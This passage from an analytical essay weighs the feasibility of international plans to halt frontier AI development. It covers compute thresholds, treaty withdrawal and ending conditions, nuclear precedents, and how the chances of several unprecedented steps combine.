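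*A Narrow Path* calls for a 20-year period in which training stays below a limit of 10²⁴ operations. To keep a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations out of reach for that long, the research ban would have to hold the fall in compute needed to a factor of 100, or about half every three years. The compute needed now halves every five to eight months, so a ban that only halved the pace of research would hold for just five to eight years. A single discovery can also cause a large drop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Two more discoveries of that size would use up most of the 20-year allowance, and a third would exceed it.

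Nuclear inspectors have never faced this problem with their basic unit, because physics limits how little plutonium a bomb can use. If the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms had fallen threefold a year, it would have reached 33 grams after five years. Technology did weaken nuclear controls in another way, because modern centrifuges can enrich uranium in far smaller buildings, and with far less electricity, than the plants of the 1940s. This made enrichment easier to hide, but a bomb-maker still needed the uranium.

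### How would a halt end?

*A Narrow Path* and the MIRI draft agreement both describe a future in which people can build powerful AI safely, so governments will want to know when the restrictions would end. Past treaties offer little help. In a paper for a July 2026 workshop, Finke compared agreements ranging from the Washington Naval Treaty to the 2015 Paris Agreement and reported that none states conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their terms for ending obligations mostly cover what happens when one unhappy member wants to leave.

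MIRI's suggested conditions for ending the halt include a closely monitored global project to develop AI. Finke thinks this would require "a perhaps unprecedented level" of coordination, and he warns that a country whose participation was compulsory could prolong the halt by refusing to take part. He proposes deciding on the conditions later, after a new organisation has spent five years drafting them. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits for two more years or let the agreement end. The danger is that they would agree on neither, and the limits would lapse whether or not AI had become safe.

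Finke would also let a member leave on four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such data centre so far took around four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in the study Finke cites. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

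An agreement based on this reasoning protects a member that leaves out of fear, but does little about one that leaves to race. The United States and China already have large data centres, so neither would need four months to build one. The MIRI draft agreement requires twelve months' notice and makes the departing country hand over or disable its chips and chip-making equipment before it leaves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

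### From "never done" to "unlikely"

It is tempting to conclude that a step no government has taken is a step no government will take, and that a plan which needs it is a bad plan. That argument relies on five premises:

1. No government has taken the step.
2. Governments have had real opportunities to take it.
3. Those opportunities resembled the one that the plan describes.
4. The plan fails without the step.
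5. A plan that will probably fail is a poor plan to recommend.

If the first three are true, the step is unlikely. The last two turn that into an objection to the plan.

Whether a step has a precedent depends on how much detail the description includes. International inspectors have visited private factories for decades, but none has visited a data centre to check how its owners train AI. Critics and advocates can therefore get the answer they want by adding or omitting details. A fair description keeps the details that made the earlier step easy or hard. By that standard, one country's gun buyback is a poor precedent for the chip search, but monitoring a missile factory is a fairly good one for monitoring chip factories.

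The record is also short. If a step has failed to happen at *n* separate opportunities, the highest chance per opportunity that still fits the record reasonably well is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. That is 45 percent after five missed opportunities and 14 percent after twenty. For many of the new steps in the AI plans, *n* is close to zero. Nobody has asked governments to find the world's AI chips, so we can infer almost nothing from the fact that they haven't done it.

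A missing precedent counts more against a plan when governments considered the step and rejected it. Washington and Moscow failed for half a century to limit the warheads they kept in storage. The United States rejected a system of biological weapons inspections after ten years of work on it. These cases are evidence against plans that require a full count of stored chips or close inspection of research laboratories. The absence of ending conditions from past treaties is weak evidence by comparison, since negotiators who want a permanent ban on nerve gas have no reason to include any.

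### Which cases count as similar?

An AI deal's prospects look poor if we compare it with all proposals to restrain a profitable technology, but better if we compare it only with deals that frightened rivals made after a crisis. In the LessWrong essay *Plan A by AI 2040*, the reviewer argues that the case against an AI deal is not obviously stronger than the case against a nuclear deal was in the late 1940s, and that the world is now further from a cold war. The reviewer also thinks the Baruch Plan "wasn't hopelessly far from working", which seems generous given the Soviet bomb project. But the reviewer admits that the long wait for an actual nuclear agreement is a reason to worry.

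Hatz lists the reasons many critics give for rejecting the nuclear comparison altogether. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, experts disagree about its risks, and it changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that researchers can learn from nuclear history without assuming the two technologies are alike. It gives them a vocabulary for rivalry, helps them recognize policies that are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

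Hatz is right about these uses, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a step is, which requires similar cases. The objection also applies to failed agreements. A critic who says that AI is too different for the IAEA to count as a precedent cannot then use the failure of the Baruch Plan to show that an AI treaty would fail.

The IAEA is the best counterexample to the argument that a lack of precedent counts against a plan. Finke points out that states had never voluntarily given an international body so much control before they accepted IAEA inspections. He thinks they accepted because they saw nuclear war as an intolerable danger, and he assumes that governments ready to negotiate over AI would see its dangers in much the same way. Hatz describes work by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb led people to take seriously proposals that would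 normally have seemed naive.

But we remember the IAEA because it succeeded. The plan to give an international authority ownership of the world's uranium mines was just as new and had the backing of the most powerful country in the world, but it was never adopted. The IAEA also gained its stronger powers only gradually. Its history shows that governments sometimes do unprecedented things, usually in small steps. Under the AI plans, governments would have to take large steps, most of them at about the same time.

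### Does political will answer the objection?

Advocates also reply that Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project wrote their plans for leaders who have become alarmed, so today's lack of political will does not refute the plans.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A's scenario is meant to stress-test a policy, so it cannot simply assume the political transformation the policy depends on. This is a fair criticism of the scenario, but it matters less for Plan A as advice, provided the advice would work once leaders wanted to follow it.

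The missing precedents count most for that proviso. Some steps are new mainly because governments have not wanted to take them, and for these an appeal to future political will is a good answer. A sufficiently frightened American president could close a data centre, sign a treaty or admit Chinese inspectors within weeks. The appeal is a weak answer for steps that are new because nobody knows how to do them. Even if governments were frightened, their inspectors would not know where a hidden cluster of 50 chips was, or whether four researchers with ordinary computers had found a better training method. More money and police would help, but nobody can estimate from past cases how much.

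How much failure a plan can tolerate also matters. Plan A predicts that the open projects would outgrow any secret one, so it could survive if governments missed some chips. The MIRI draft agreement has to keep every attempt to build superintelligence from succeeding, so a gap in the research ban or the chip search would harm it more.

### Several new steps at once

A plan that needs one unprecedented step may be a reasonable gamble, but a plan that needs several can be unlikely to succeed even if each step is plausible. If a plan needs five such steps, and each has an independent 70 percent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent.

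In practice the steps would not be independent. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that some event badly frightens American and Chinese leaders. If it happens, each of the five steps has a 90 percent chance of success, and if it does not, each has a 10 percent chance. Any one step then has a 34 percent chance overall. If the steps were independent, the chance that all five succeed would be 0.34⁵, or less than half of one percent. Because they all depend on the same event, the correct figure is 0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.7 × 0.1⁵, or about 18 percent. That is almost 40 times as high, but still only about half the chance of a single step.

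Suppose two of the five steps are technical, such as finding the small clusters and verifying the research ban, and even frightened leaders would succeed at each of those two only half the time. The chance of all five succeeding falls to about 5 percent. On these invented but not absurd numbers, once leaders are afraid, the two technical steps reduce the plan's chance of success more than the other three do.

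One step can also make another harder. A harsh search for chips, backed by the threat of force, might discourage hesitant countries from joining. Plan A's requirement that companies publish their algorithms would build trust, but it would also make each hidden chip more useful to a cheat. When success at one step makes success at another less likely, the chance that both succeed could be even lower than the product of their separate chances.

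Published estimates of Plan A's chances are hard to combine because they may overlap. Friedman reports that individual Plan A authors gave the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of occurring, and that their analysis put the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. If the first estimate covers only whether governments would sign, multiplying it by the 52 percent chance of survival gives a 1.6 to 8 percent chance that the plan is adopted and lasts a decade. If it covers the whole scenario, which includes a deal that lasts until 2040, it already allows for collapse, and multiplying would count that risk twice.
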